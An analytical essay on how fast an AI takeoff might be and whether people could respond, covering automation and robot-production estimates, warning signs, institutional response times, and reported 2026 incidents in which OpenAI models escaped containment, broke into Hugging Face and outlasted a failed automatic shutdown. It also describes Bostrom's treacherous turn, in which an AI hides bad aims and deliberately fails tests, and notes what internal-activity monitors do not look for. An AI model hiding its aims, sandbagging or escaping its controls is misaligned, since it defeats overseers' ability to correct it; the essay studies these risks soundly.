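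Suppose developers think their AIs are equally likely to have good aims or hidden bad ones, and that testing would expose the bad aims in one out of ten models that have them. If a single model passes before the jump, the chance that its aims are bad falls only from 50 to 47 percent. If twelve models in a row pass, it falls to 22 percent, and if 36 monthly models pass, it falls to about 2 percent. But if testing never exposes such aims, the chance stays at 50 percent however many models pass. It would also fall much less if all the models hid their aims in the same way, because the tests would not be independent.

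A gradual rise therefore helps a great deal if AIs with bad aims sometimes give themselves away, but hardly at all otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares could defend their conclusion without a jump by showing that such AIs would hide their aims almost perfectly, or that developers would carry on after catching them. Both are possible, and how companies behave now gives some support to the second. But a conclusion can't be more probable than any premise it needs. Alexander estimates that Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of human extinction at around 95 to 99 percent. To be that confident of extinction even with a gradual rise, they would have to be at least as confident that nothing people learned in those three years would be enough to prevent it.

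The case for an immediate ban depends on speed in a different way. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) finds an unstated premise in the book, that waiting for further red flags makes no sense. Waiting for proof would be too dangerous if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but the review calls that possibility the weakest part of the argument. If the rise took three years, waiting would bring some evidence, but it would also let companies get closer to the danger and become more committed to continuing.

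In the comments on *The Problem*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a couple of extra years of testing were enough to make AI safe, society might be able to gain those years with measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. He doesn't believe they would be enough. Bensinger's case for stopping doesn't need near certainty of disaster. He argues that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing unless every alternative was worse. MacAskill and Shlegeris believe there are better alternatives, including safety work alongside the AIs of the next few years and the option of slowing down later, but a sudden jump in AI capabilities would rule out most of them.

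## From superhuman ability to human obsolescence

Whether a takeoff lasts a weekend or three years, it ends with software running in a data center. People would become obsolete only if that software could also run factories, win wars or do their jobs.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that discussions of AI risk blur the difference between an AI's capability, meaning how well it solves the tasks people set it, and its power, meaning how much it can change its surroundings. Power depends on whether the AI has money, machines and people who follow its instructions. Their example is the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It begins with proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but goes on to include ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if it has the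 means.

An AI might take those means for itself by inventing technology that people can't resist. This takes two days in Barrat's first book and takes Sable months. Or people might build robots and factories for AI to run. Published estimates of how often these could double in number range from every week to every year or two. Finally, companies might replace workers one job at a time because AI is cheaper. Lovely thinks competition will drive them to do so, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.

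### Inventions that need experiments

Barrat's superintelligence relies on molecular machines that copy themselves. Other writers find biology more promising because organisms already do this. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post, points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. The commenter imagines engineered organisms that multiply as fast and then build ordinary factories and mines. At one doubling every two days, a gram of them would become a tonne in about 40 days and a million tonnes in about 80.

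Living things show that such growth is physically possible, which makes the idea harder to dismiss than most inventions in fiction. But fruit flies double only while they have food, and they can't mine raw materials. Whoever designed the organism would have to predict how thousands of new parts behave together in conditions nobody has measured.

A simulation can replace an experiment only if people already know enough to write the simulation. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins well, but it learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point with two other systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because the rules of chess are enough to simulate the game perfectly. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which a better car can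 drive in more places and so collects better data. This took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn something that people don't yet know. In medicine or economic policy, AI would probably need experiments on people, and they think societies won't and shouldn't allow a rapid increase in such experiments.

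This is a strong argument about companies that obey the law, but an AI trying to seize power wouldn't ask for permission. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology. They argue that society should respond by strengthening its defenses. Even an AI that ignored every rule would still have to wait for cells to grow and materials to react.

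### Ninety days of thinking and ten of waiting

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for the results of ten one-day experiments. An AI that thinks *s* times as fast and cuts the waiting to 1/*k* of its former length finishes the project faster by a factor of

gain = 1 ÷ (0.9/s + 0.1/k)

If the AI only thinks faster, *k* stays at 1 and the gain can never exceed ten, because the ten days of waiting remain.

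| Speed of thought | Experiments | Length of project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10, one after another | 100 days | None |
| 10 times human | 10, one after another | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times human | 10, one after another | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Infinite | 10, one after another | 10 days | 10 times |
| Infinite | 2, one after another | 2 days | 50 times |
| Infinite | 10 at once | 1 day | 100 times |

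The usual reply to this objection is that a better mind would run fewer unnecessary experiments, as the row with two experiments illustrates. People often run an experiment because they haven't thought hard enough about the results they already have. A superintelligence might get the answer from old data, or choose tests that settle several questions at once.

How many tests an AI can save depends on how much it doesn't know. Suppose one of a thousand designs works and nothing yet known favors any of them. A researcher who tries them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. An AI would need only ten if it could devise tests that always ruled out half of the remaining designs. Even a more intelligent AI couldn't reliably manage with fewer, because it takes at least ten yes-or-no answers to pick out one possibility in a thousand. If existing knowledge had already ruled out all but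 eight designs, three tests would be enough.

Intelligence can replace many experiments, but it can't supply facts that nobody has observed. An AI could also run a thousand tests at once, but it would need a thousand sets of equipment and someone or something to operate them. Some experiments are also inherently slow. If a project needs five month-long tests, and each depends on the result of the one before, it will take at least five months.

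Drug development is close to the worst case for speeding up work through greater intelligence. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug for lung scarring, but doctors still had to give it to patients and see how their lungs responded. A more intelligent AI might have found a better drug, or found this one sooner, without making the patients respond faster.

An AI that wanted power could skip clinical trials and wouldn't need its inventions to be safe, so the pace of drug development can't be used to estimate how long a takeover would take. But the two days in Barrat's story leave almost no time for trial and error. The AI would have to get a new kind of machine right on nearly the first attempt, using existing data and whatever equipment was available. A takeover lasting months would allow dozens of short experiments, so the pace of laboratory work doesn't rule it out. An AI also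 might not need an invention, since Sable gets much of its power from money and human helpers.

### How fast robots could build robots

An economy run by machines could grow much faster than one run by people, even if AI never became superintelligent. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how much faster. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, though he says current systems are not close to this. He argues that such an AI could also control robots, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He assumes no other new technology.

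Binder's data come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. If machines can do all the work, these figures are enough to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself, using a method the mathematician John von Neumann worked out. Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year.

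The economy doesn't grow like that today because extra factories would have no workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In Binder's economy, workers can be manufactured cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumes, growth would not slow much.

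The growth rate depends on how much of the output people reinvest. In a simplified example, machines worth 100 units make another 100 units of machines each year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest all of this, their stock doubles every year. If they consume half of it, the stock grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months, the same doubling time Binder gives for an economy that reinvests half its output.

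These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total production, because it has few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might hire more people while the boom lasted.

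Binder also considers what would happen if AI could do all but one task in 20. Everyone could then work on the remaining task, so production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. The same arithmetic capped the gain in the research project at tenfold, because a tenth of the work was unavoidable. Kapoor and Narayanan treat bottlenecks as a reason to expect slow growth, while Binder points out how much production can grow before bottlenecks limit it. His figure is too high if the remaining task needs skills that few people have. A shortage of experienced electricians, for example, could hold up construction long before other workers had retrained.

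Denain and Rivière (2026) look at the start of this process in more detail in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organization Epoch AI. They assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of these gears, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

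Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They compare this with American production during the Second World War. The United States went from increasing its fighter plane output by 25 percent a year to nearly tripling it every year, but needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

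Ten million robots, each working 168 hours a week, would work as many hours as about 42 million full-time employees, or a little over 1 percent of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If the number of robots then doubled every year, it would reach a billion in a little under seven years. By that rough calculation, robots could match the working hours of the entire human workforce about ten years after the surge in demand began. That would be very fast by the standards of economic history, but far slower than the takeovers in the books.

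In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss much faster growth, including the case for doubling times of a week. They describe three phases: AI first directs human labor, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
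| Binder | Fully automatic economy, 2017 methods, everything reinvested | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| Binder | The same, with half the output reinvested | 20 months | About 17 years |
| Binder | The same as the first row, but without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Up to 20 years |
| Davidson and MacAskill | Doubling every week | 1 week | 10 weeks |

Binder's estimates rest on existing methods of production, so the main doubt is whether AI could carry out every step of them. A weekly doubling would also require inventing new kinds of machines, which would take the slow experiments described above. Learning from production would help, but less than one might expect. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. If people had made a million robots, and AIs then learned ten times as much from each new one, the next million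 would provide three and a half doublings of experience instead of one. But when the total later rose from four million to eight million, the gain would be only about 1.2 doublings. After the one large boost, the AIs would again have to double production to keep lowering costs.

The first of Davidson and MacAskill's phases matters most for the near future because it doesn't require robots. An AI with enough money or authority could direct human workers from the first day. People would still be needed to do the work, but they would no longer decide its purpose.

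### What robots could do in 2026

General-purpose AI had begun to control robots by the summer of 2026. According to Binder, language models could run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Developers had also used similar methods to train systems on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. These systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

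These examples give some support to Binder's claim that an AI good at remote work could also operate a robot, but folding laundry is much easier than running a factory. Denain and Rivière write that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and that customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Small error rates also add up. A job with 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, would succeed only 36 percent of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the gap between capability and reliability, and consider it a major reason AI agents have been slow to take over real tasks.

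### Replacing workers because it pays

The argument of *Obsolete* doesn't depend on superintelligence or on an AI that wants power. Lovely describes companies spending enormous sums to build a machine that would produce labor itself. Owners have always been able to replace some workers with equipment, but they still needed people, who take decades to raise and educate and who can ask for more money. AI that could do any job would remove that need. Once one company used it to cut costs, its rivals would have to follow or lose their customers. A company could therefore have good reason to replace its workers even if it regretted the overall result.

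Lovely expects owners and employers to gain most from this, because money that used to go to workers would go to the machines' owners. The argument explains why companies would want to replace workers, but not how long that would take.

Kapoor and Narayanan think this transition would take decades. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organizations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the others. They had studied about 50 systems that use statistics to make important decisions about people, for example to predict crime or set insurance premiums. Most still relied on simple techniques that were decades old, largely because complicated models can fail unexpectedly. One hospital program for detecting sepsis did well in its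 developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to look for antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed for the sepsis.

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by putting a motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and reorganized and retrained their workers to match.

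Jobs may also survive after AI has learned their tasks. In a slide talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The profession is now forecast to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists outperform AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. When AI makes one kind of work cheap, people can also move to work that it doesn't yet do.

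### Whether AI could do the adopting

The most important reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that an AI, unlike an electric motor, might redesign the factory around itself. Binder writes that the spread of human-level AI would look less like the spread of cars or trains than like the arrival of skilled workers. A new employee reads the manuals, asks colleagues how things work and fits into the existing organization. An AI that could do the same would save its employer much of the trouble of adopting it. Binder adds that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

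The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, goes further. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn any calculation about what AI can't do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published in September 2025, answers that the obstacles lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. But in a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

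Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right about air traffic control, where the main obstacles are institutional. Their argument is weaker where a new company can avoid such obstacles by starting without human employees. Suppose an established industry needs decades to reorganize, but a firm run by AI enters with 0.1 percent of the market and doubles its share every year. It would have half the market after nine years, or after about 15 if its share grew by 50 percent a year. Competition can therefore make the transition faster than the decades they expect, but even a very successful newcomer would need years, and it could grow only where the law let it operate.

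Part of the disagreement is about where AI learns. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the debate, *AI 2027* has a company develop superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect each advance to depend on real-world experience with the previous one. Laboratories produced the mathematics results of 2026 without mathematicians having to change how they work. But a computer can't check whether a hospital has become better run the way it can check a proof.

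*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it an ordinary technology. The objection is sound, because slow adoption gives people more time but is very little evidence that they will still have a role at the end of it.

### Early evidence on adoption and jobs

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first popular products. It accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and the estimated gain in labor productivity was less than one percentage point. Binder points out that people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer, which only 20 percent of adults had adopted after three years. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this comparison ignores how much people use AI and how much more a computer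 cost than access to a chatbot.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures don't settle whether adoption will take one decade or four, because the first few years would look much the same either way. The figures also cover AI that still needed a person to direct it, while Binder's argument is about AI that could take over a whole job. No company could have adopted that kind of AI in 2026 because it didn't exist.

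The early evidence on jobs gives Lovely's argument only limited support. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in April 2025 that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had already lost many jobs to AI. In many others, studies found that AI helped professionals modestly and assisted them more than it replaced them. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment was below 5 percent and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

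Broad figures like these could miss the early stages of the replacement Lovely expects, because a company can give a junior analyst's work to AI and leave the post empty without laying anyone off or announcing anything.

### Who stays in control

Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to remain in charge even when AI does most of the work. A growing share of human jobs would consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. They think companies have strong business reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and that regulators can add more where necessary.

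The research project suggests why companies might also want less oversight. If human review takes up a tenth of the time a process takes, a company that leaves the review unchanged can speed up the process at most tenfold, however fast AI makes the rest. It can beat that limit only by shortening the review or dropping it. A self-driving car company that did so would soon face the consequences of its crashes. Companies whose mistakes take years to appear, or mostly hurt other people, would have less to lose, and Lovely's account of competition fits these companies best.

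Binder has a similar fear about governments, which have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers and have had to give them some say in return. If production doubled every year, a country that automated two years before its rival would produce four times as much, so few governments could risk refusing to automate. Once machines supplied both the revenue and the army, rulers could ignore their people, as some who live on oil money already do. People might then have good food and housing but no control over the decisions that shaped their lives.

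## How much warning there would be, and whether people could respond in time

People could slow or redirect most of these changes if they saw them coming early enough. The books say people might get little warning, which can mean several things. There might be no visible sign of danger, people might see signs but disagree about what they mean, or the danger might become obvious to everyone only when it is too late to act. The speed of the takeoff matters most in the last case.

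### An AI that waits

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that there might be no warning at all, because an AI with bad aims might wait to act on them until its makers could no longer stop it. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. Until then, the AI would behave better as it became more intelligent, because it would better understand what its makers wanted to see. He adds that it might deliberately fail some tests so that people underestimate it. A takeoff of thirty years might then give no more warning than one of thirty days, because people would spend those years watching an AI that behaved well.

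To succeed, the AI would have to hide its aims from the time it first had them, possibly even from monitors that look at more than its behavior. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it writes, and send anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. Such detectors might expose an AI that was only pretending to behave well. But they look for things like unauthorized access and data theft, and an AI still waiting to act wouldn't be doing either yet.

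### Smoke under the door

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people would see signs but disagree about them. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10 percent of students responded. He thinks the students with company held back because they were afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubted the smoke.

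A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but it lets people leave without fear of losing face, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as such an alarm for general AI. He added that five years before a major invention arrives, it often seems decades away, even to the people working on it. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and flew two years later. A commenter on the website MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. Both observations can be true, and repeated false alarms make people less likely to believe a real one.

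Yudkowsky has been right about milestones so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explanatory page on the essay, suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Models reached that standard in 2025, but there was no such agreement. AI had already passed other proposed milestones, such as winning at chess and Go, without convincing most people that general AI was close.

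Fast growth also makes early signs easy to dismiss. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that on current trends the total research effort of AI systems would grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, AI would do 4 percent as much research as people one year before matching them, and 0.16 percent as much two years before. A skeptic could therefore be right that AI contributed almost nothing to research until about a year before it contributed half.

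### A runaway process

In Good's and Barrat's accounts, people can easily see the danger, but only when it is too late. The machines in Good's paragraph don't need to hide, because they design their successors faster than people can follow. Barrat's Busy Child doubles its intelligence about every five hours. If its makers noticed when it was twice as intelligent as any human, they would have about 43 hours before it was a thousand times as intelligent. That is easily enough time to switch off a computer, but not to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. So whether a warning comes too late depends on who has to respond as well as on how fast the takeoff is.

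### Whether people would learn from early failures

Gradualists reply that the first AI with bad aims is unlikely to be the first one clever enough to hide them. They expect weaker systems to fail in ways that people can see and survive. Writers call such a failure a *warning shot* if it alerts people to a larger danger.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. While staff were trying it out, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to it, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access. This is a small example of how gradualists hope people will correct each model while its mistakes are still minor.

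Pessimists answer that people get used to such failures if agents break rules every week and nothing terrible follows. Bostrom worries that people would pay attention but learn the wrong lesson. Suppose driverless trucks crash because their software misjudges the traffic, and better software then prevents the crashes. After many cases like this, engineers would have good evidence that more intelligent AI is safer. That rule would hold until an AI was intelligent enough to carry out a treacherous turn, and engineers couldn't tell from the record of crashes when that would be.

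Bostrom's objection works best for accidents caused by incompetence. An AI deliberately getting around its controls is a different kind of warning, because making it more capable wouldn't obviously help. Several of the 2026 incidents involved this behavior.

### Why institutions can't simply speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse write about what happens after people notice the danger. They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that human decisions would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. The United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations,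 later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people would still need as long as before to read a report, argue about it and change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century at its original pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

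Institutions add their own delays. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, even though thousands of people were dying every week and everyone involved wanted to hurry. One possible reason for the delay is that the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress. They think superintelligent advisers could improve decisions, and they want governments to remove obstacles to using such advisers before the need arises. But officials would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it, and other countries would have to agree to any international measures.

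Their argument is strongest for routine procedures, because institutions can move much faster in an emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act, a long and complicated law, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but nobody disputed that the attacks had happened. When people dispute a danger, the debate can take far longer than the procedure. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases would damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 1987. Formal negotiations on the protocol took about nine months of those thirteen years.

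### Three takeoffs and five responses

The table lists how long several real responses took and compares each with takeoffs of three lengths. The percentages show how much of the takeoff would be over by the time people finished responding, if they started on its first day.

| Response | Time | One-week takeoff | Six-month takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine meeting, counted from trial results | Almost a month | Too late | About 16% | Under 2% |
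| Emergency law: Patriot Act, counted from the attacks | 45 days | Too late | 25% | 2.5% |
| Outside safety review: METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Too late | 42% | 4% |
| Treaty: Montreal Protocol, from first formal talks to taking effect | 25 months | Too late | Too late | 42% |
| Ordinary law: EU AI Act, from proposal to taking effect | 39 months | Too late | Too late | 65% |

These figures are generous, because people wouldn't start responding on the first day. If they didn't agree that there was a danger until halfway through a five-year takeoff, they would have 30 months left, enough for the treaty but not for the AI Act. Halfway through a six-month takeoff, they would have 13 weeks left, and a review like METR's would leave only two of those to act on its findings.

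A law that takes years to pass may also be out of date by the time it takes effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill mostly about specific uses of AI. If technology had been advancing ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the 39 months between the proposal and the Act's entry into force would have contained more than 30 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

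If takeoff lasted a week, people could rely only on what they had already prepared, such as automatic shutdowns and staff with the authority to use them. Six months would allow time for emergency laws and company decisions, but not for a treaty unless countries had already negotiated most of it. Five years would be enough for nearly everything in the table, unless people spent most of that time disagreeing about whether the danger was real.

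### OpenAI's two pauses

The incidents of 2026 give some real response times. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this came to light in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. When it announced these steps on August 18, it estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

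This shows that a company can respond to a warning within days, even when doing so hurts it considerably. But people disagreed about how serious the warning was. Under a voluntary policy, OpenAI must "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability, until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported on July 25 that experts thought the company might already have crossed that line. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level. Setting a threshold in advance saves time deciding what to do, but people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

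TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, another OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with work that let them use tools. It said it would resume this work once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and finished further testing.

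OpenAI responded more strongly to the second failure than to the first, although contacting a chatbot is much less harmful than breaking into another company. The September pause covered more kinds of work, and OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. This suggests that people there were not getting used to such failures, which counts against the pessimists. But the evidence comes from one company over about three months, when the US Senate was already investigating it. OpenAI said that it expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Repeated pauses could mean that the company takes every warning seriously, or that it now treats a warning as a short interruption before work resumes.

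The September escape also counts against the gradualists' hopes. OpenAI had spent much of the summer working to isolate its models better, and one still got out. People noticed the escape, but they had not learned enough from the previous failure to prevent it.

Warnings sometimes reached outsiders much later. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. A similar delay would take up about half of a six-month takeoff.

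### What a 35-second stop can do

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the company's new safeguards, including one for the failed shutdown. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, and it is designed to stop the models if the system itself fails. A working stop of this kind could have ended the September run less than 19 minutes after the escape, instead of about two hours and 50 minutes.

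But the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act. Under the targets OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full time, the stop would account for about 1 percent of the total delay.

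Even an hour is short compared with the takeoffs in the books. Barrat's Busy Child would become only about 15 percent more intelligent in that time. So a well-prepared company could respond to a visible danger even in a two-day takeoff, as long as the AI was still on the company's own machines. The system couldn't stop copies running elsewhere, like Sable's in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. It also wouldn't help against the AI Bostrom describes, because nobody would have a reason to give the order.

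### How governments responded

Government leaders were hearing the warnings by the autumn of 2026. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for a slowdown. When the people building a technology ask for it to slow down, others can worry about it without looking foolish, which is much of what Yudkowsky wanted from a fire alarm. In that respect his essay was too pessimistic, though it took actual failures to bring this about.

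People still disagreed about what to do. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to go ahead at full speed, and an agreement that executives signed with Trump that month relied mainly on self-regulation. TechSpot reports that the companies' calls for a joint slowdown had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Laws against collusion, though useful, could discourage companies from responding together. The situation was much like Yudkowsky's room full of smoke, in that people could already see signs of danger.

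Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on November 9, seven weeks after the September escape, which is quick for diplomacy. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also commit to sharing information about serious incidents and to early warning systems. These measures would shorten the delay that Australia experienced, but so far they are only promises, and the declaration sets no deadlines. On international cooperation, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

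The UN is working on a longer schedule. In September, Secretary-General António Guterres said that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados on November 23, he asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. If they meet that deadline, the framework will be ready about sixteen months after the Hugging Face incident came to light, and countries will then have to put it into practice. Guterres won't be in charge of the work because he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

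A year would be very fast for a treaty-like agreement, but it might not be fast compared with AI progress. If models everywhere were improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic's are, they would make two years of progress at the old rate while countries negotiated. The framework could still matter if takeoff lasted five years, but it would come too late if takeoff lasted six months.

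Governments can partly avoid this problem by starting before an emergency. The EU AI Act took more than three years, but because the Commission proposed it in 2021, companies building the most advanced models already had a legal duty to adopt safety policies when the Hugging Face attack came to light. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, urges governments to pass safeguards that already have agreement and strengthen them repeatedly as AI improves. OpenAI has an interest in what those first rules contain, but the approach would suit a takeoff of uncertain length. Amending a law that already has inspectors and reporting channels should be faster than setting them up during a crisis.

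## What reviewers and experts based their verdicts on

Most voters and officials will rely on someone else's verdict, usually a book review or a survey of experts, to decide whether to worry about a fast takeoff. Few will check a model of software research themselves. Reviewers have judged these books for more than a decade, often for reasons that have little to do with how long a takeoff would last.

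### What the reviews say about speed

Some early readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cared a lot about speed. The science writer Brian Clegg, who reviewed it on Goodreads in July 2014, noted that its dates for AI were very vague and doubted Good's assumption that a superintelligent machine could design a better one. A software engineer called Joseph read the book to find out why anyone expected a takeoff of hours or days. He wrote in February 2015 that it had left his question largely unanswered, and that everything he knew about software made him expect slow, gradual progress.

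Another reader, Manny, agreed with Bostrom in 2018. He thought a slow takeoff would probably last "at most a year or two" and that a fast one might last seconds. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so Manny, like the Fourmilab reviewer, predicted a faster takeoff than Bostrom had.

Such reactions reveal little about readers in general. On Goodreads, about 21,600 people had rated the book, but there was only about one written review for every ten ratings. Two-thirds of the raters gave it four or five stars, which doesn't mean they agreed with it. One reviewer, Riku Sayuj, hesitated between two stars and four because he thought the book had many exciting ideas but developed few of them.

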